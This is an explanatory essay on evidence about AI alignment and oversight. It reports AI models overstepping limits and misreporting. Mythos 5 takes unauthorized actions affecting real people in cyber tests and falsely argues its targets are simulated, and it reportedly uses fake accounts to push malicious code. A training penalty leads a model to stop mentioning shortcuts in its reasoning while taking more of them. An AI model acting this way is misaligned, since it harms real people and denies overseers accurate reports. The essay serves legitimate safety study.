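A model's awareness that it is being tested could make its behaviour look better or worse than usual. It may be more careful because it expects a grade, or reckless because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often argued, on invalid grounds,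 that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to think the test is a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because the models suspected a test.

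The same doubt applies to the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in the sandbox. In an extreme case, a model could recognize 96 percent of the sandbox tests and behave perfectly in them, break the rules in about three quarters of the rest, which it took to be real, and still score 3.1 percent overall. This case is hypothetical, but Mythos 5.2's score alone can't rule it out. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

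One remedy is to rely less on tests of the finished model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because test planes didn't crash. They want AI developers to build the argument for a model's safety in the same way, from the start of its development. This is sensible, but engineers understand wings far better than anyone yet understands large neural networks, so an argument from a model's design would start out weaker than one for an aircraft.

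### A penalty that hid the problem

Developers also monitor models while they work, usually by having another model read their actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how such oversight could degrade as models improve. By December, the institute had tracked the properties of models that make monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

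Google has described how training can weaken monitoring. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words about shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If shortcuts increased in line with the signs of them, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

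In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

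The run was small and didn't lead to a Google product, but it shows how a company could think a problem was improving when it was getting worse. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

### When fewer failures are still too many

Suppose that models really are becoming more reliable. That may still not be enough, because people will also use them for far more. If a system takes N high-stakes actions, and each has an independent chance ε of a disastrous failure, then

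P(no failure) = (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup> ≈ e<sup>−εN</sup>

An AI that takes N actions with a failure rate of ε per action is expected to fail εN times. The risk therefore falls only if the failure rate drops faster than the number of actions grows.

| Chance of failure per action | Number of actions | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | 37% |
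| 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

In the second row, the system is ten times as reliable as in the first, but people trust it with a hundred times as many actions, and disaster becomes almost certain. A hundred million actions is not an outlandish number. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If each took one high-stakes action an hour, they would take about 260 million in a year. (Most of what agents do today is nowhere near that serious.)

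The violation rates in the sandbox results are far higher than such failure rates. At 3.1 percent, Mythos 5.2 would have an even chance of at least one violation in 22 independent scenarios, and Mythos 5 would have more than an even chance in two.

But copies of one model share the same flaws, so their failures are not independent. In the extreme case of perfect correlation, either every copy fails or none does, and the chance of any failure stays at one in a million however many copies there are. But a catastrophe that requires a thousand copies to fail together then has the same one in a million chance, whereas it would practically never happen if failures at these rates were independent.

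Most failures are also recoverable. If people catch and reverse 999 out of every 1,000, the ten expected failures in the second row become 0.01 irreversible ones, and the chance of avoiding any irreversible failure rises to 99 percent. Recovery at that rate reduces irreversible failures as much as making the model a thousand times more reliable would. But people have to notice a failure in time and still be able to undo it, and a system seeking power would try to prevent both.

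Developers hope to catch failures with several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, but if they always fail in the same circumstances, the risk is 10 percent, the same as with one safeguard. Even a 1 percent chance of something that defeats all ten would keep the overall risk from falling below 1 percent.

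Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. For example, a sudden jump in capability (a "sharp left turn") might defeat several safeguards at once, and a developer in a hurry may skip any safeguard that makes its system worse or slower. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

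### Supervising something more capable

Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where they can't, and mostly relies on help from other AI systems.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a 400-page contract allows a rent increase. She can't read all of it, but if one system cites a clause and the other shows that a later clause cancels it, she only has to read those two clauses. Debate assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Another approach divides a hard task into pieces that a person can check. In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model learns from the flawed judgements of a weaker supervisor, and researchers hope that it will learn what the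 supervisor meant without copying the mistakes.

Experiments show that these methods help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 60 percent without it. However, these judges were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't read the stories, and a judge who can't follow the arguments would be in a worse position.

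Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a gap in ability in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model as the supervisor and a larger one as the student. They measured how much of the gap the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is how well the student does when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60 percent right, the student gets 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 percent of the gap in some cases where the two models were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, a task close to what alignment training needs.

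*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and model widens. It used four games in which a weaker overseer plays against a stronger model, and rated the models' general ability on a scale like the one for chess players, where a 400-point favourite wins about ten games in eleven. With a gap of 400 points, the overseer would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 percent of the time in the other three games, which included finding a flaw hidden in computer code. These estimates allow for a chain of models in which each oversees a slightly stronger one, and they fell further for stronger systems.

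Games are a rough substitute for supervising real research, and better oversight methods may be more effective. But the results so far suggest that oversight weakens as the capability gap between overseer and AI grows, by an amount that depends heavily on the task. That is a reason to keep the gap small, which becomes harder if AI speeds up AI research.

Bowkis and colleagues see a further difficulty with dividing up a task, which is that some of the pieces will still call for judgement. If the question is whether the next model is safe, for example, one piece might be how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one, and experts disagree about that too.

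### Alignment research done by AI

Many researchers hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. It already can on problems with a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. They reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

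AI does much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. On this evidence, research judgement has not improved along with general capability, though the test is small and the experts' labels may be wrong.

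The gap between work that a computer can check and work that takes judgement may hurt alignment research most. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability research usually has a measurable target, such as a benchmark score, while nobody can safely test whether a very powerful model is aligned by deploying it. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results mean. If AI speeds up measurable research more than other research, automation could widen the gap between capability and alignment even while improving both.

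Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research that shows the next generation to be safe. They argue that even if the agents are honest and aren't trying to sabotage anything, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no person would make them, and the agents produce far more work than people can read closely.

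Errors in alignment papers can also be correlated. Suppose that ten papers each double the odds that a new model is honest rather than scheming, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten rest on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the chance is still 33 percent. Each paper might be correct on its own, and the only mistake would be combining them as if they were independent. Scientists usually find such mistakes by trial and error, but here the first error could be releasing a dangerous system.

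This argument shows how automated alignment research could go wrong, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. Human researchers also share assumptions, and if powerful AI arrives soon, they may not finish the work in time without help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research questions whose answers people know but the agents don't, and having one team hide errors in a body of research to see whether another can find them.

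People still set the general direction of research and decide whether to release a model, but they check very little of what agents do. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That is about one in a million of all records. The monitors check the rest, but they are AI systems too and may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

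### Whether alignment is solvable, and whether it would be enough

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, rejects the idea that researchers could solve alignment once and for all. He argues that alignment has no clear target, that nobody could guarantee hitting one, and that hitting one would not make society safe.

He argues that human values, the target of alignment, conflict and change, and that AI may itself change them. He also warns against judging alignment by results. If an AI system had invented today's language-model architecture in 2000, its developers would have been delighted, and a disaster decades later would not show that the system had been misaligned.

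These are serious problems for anyone who wants AI to promote human values in general. They matter less for preventing extinction, since people with very different values mostly agree that AI shouldn't kill them. Disempowerment is a harder case. A developer could not simply tell a system to avoid it, because even the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 disagreed about what it would include.

Großmann bases his claim that alignment is not solvable partly on results from computer science, which show that no general procedure can decide for every possible AI system whether it will always behave as specified. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every possible computer program whether it will ever stop, but programmers still write programs that they can prove will stop. Developers need only one AI system that they have good reason to trust, and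 the impossibility results don't rule that out.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and calls safe, highly capable AI a logical impossibility. Yao argues that as capability grows, so does the damage a failure could do, and the failure rate that society can tolerate shrinks towards zero. The possible damage does grow with capability, which makes the problem in the failure-rate calculation worse. But the proof assumes that this damage grows without limit, whereas for people alive today it can't exceed everyone's death. The tolerable failure rate would therefore be extremely low, but not zero. If society tolerates an accident that kills ten people once a century, and wants larger accidents to be proportionally rarer, it would tolerate one that kills all 8.2 billion people once in 82 billion years.

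Yao also argues that safe systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This argument would be decisive if developers chose systems at random, but training is a search for particular behaviour. Finding out how well that search works requires experiments.

Großmann's last claim, that alignment is not sufficient, is the strongest. Systems that each behave acceptably can do harm together or through their effects on society. He cites a study of predictive policing, in which a program sends more officers to a district, they record more crime there, and the program then sends still more. In another study, organizations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but followed ethical principles less well, although the developer had trained the underlying models on those principles. Gradual disempowerment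 would be the extreme case, in which every system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost control.

Alignment is still important as a form of risk control, as Großmann himself says. A society of misaligned systems would have all of these problems and worse ones. But his argument creates a difficulty for people who want to halt AI development until someone solves alignment, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does. If no one can ever certify that alignment is solved, the halt would never end. Its supporters would have to say how much remaining risk they would accept and what evidence would persuade them that the risk was that low.
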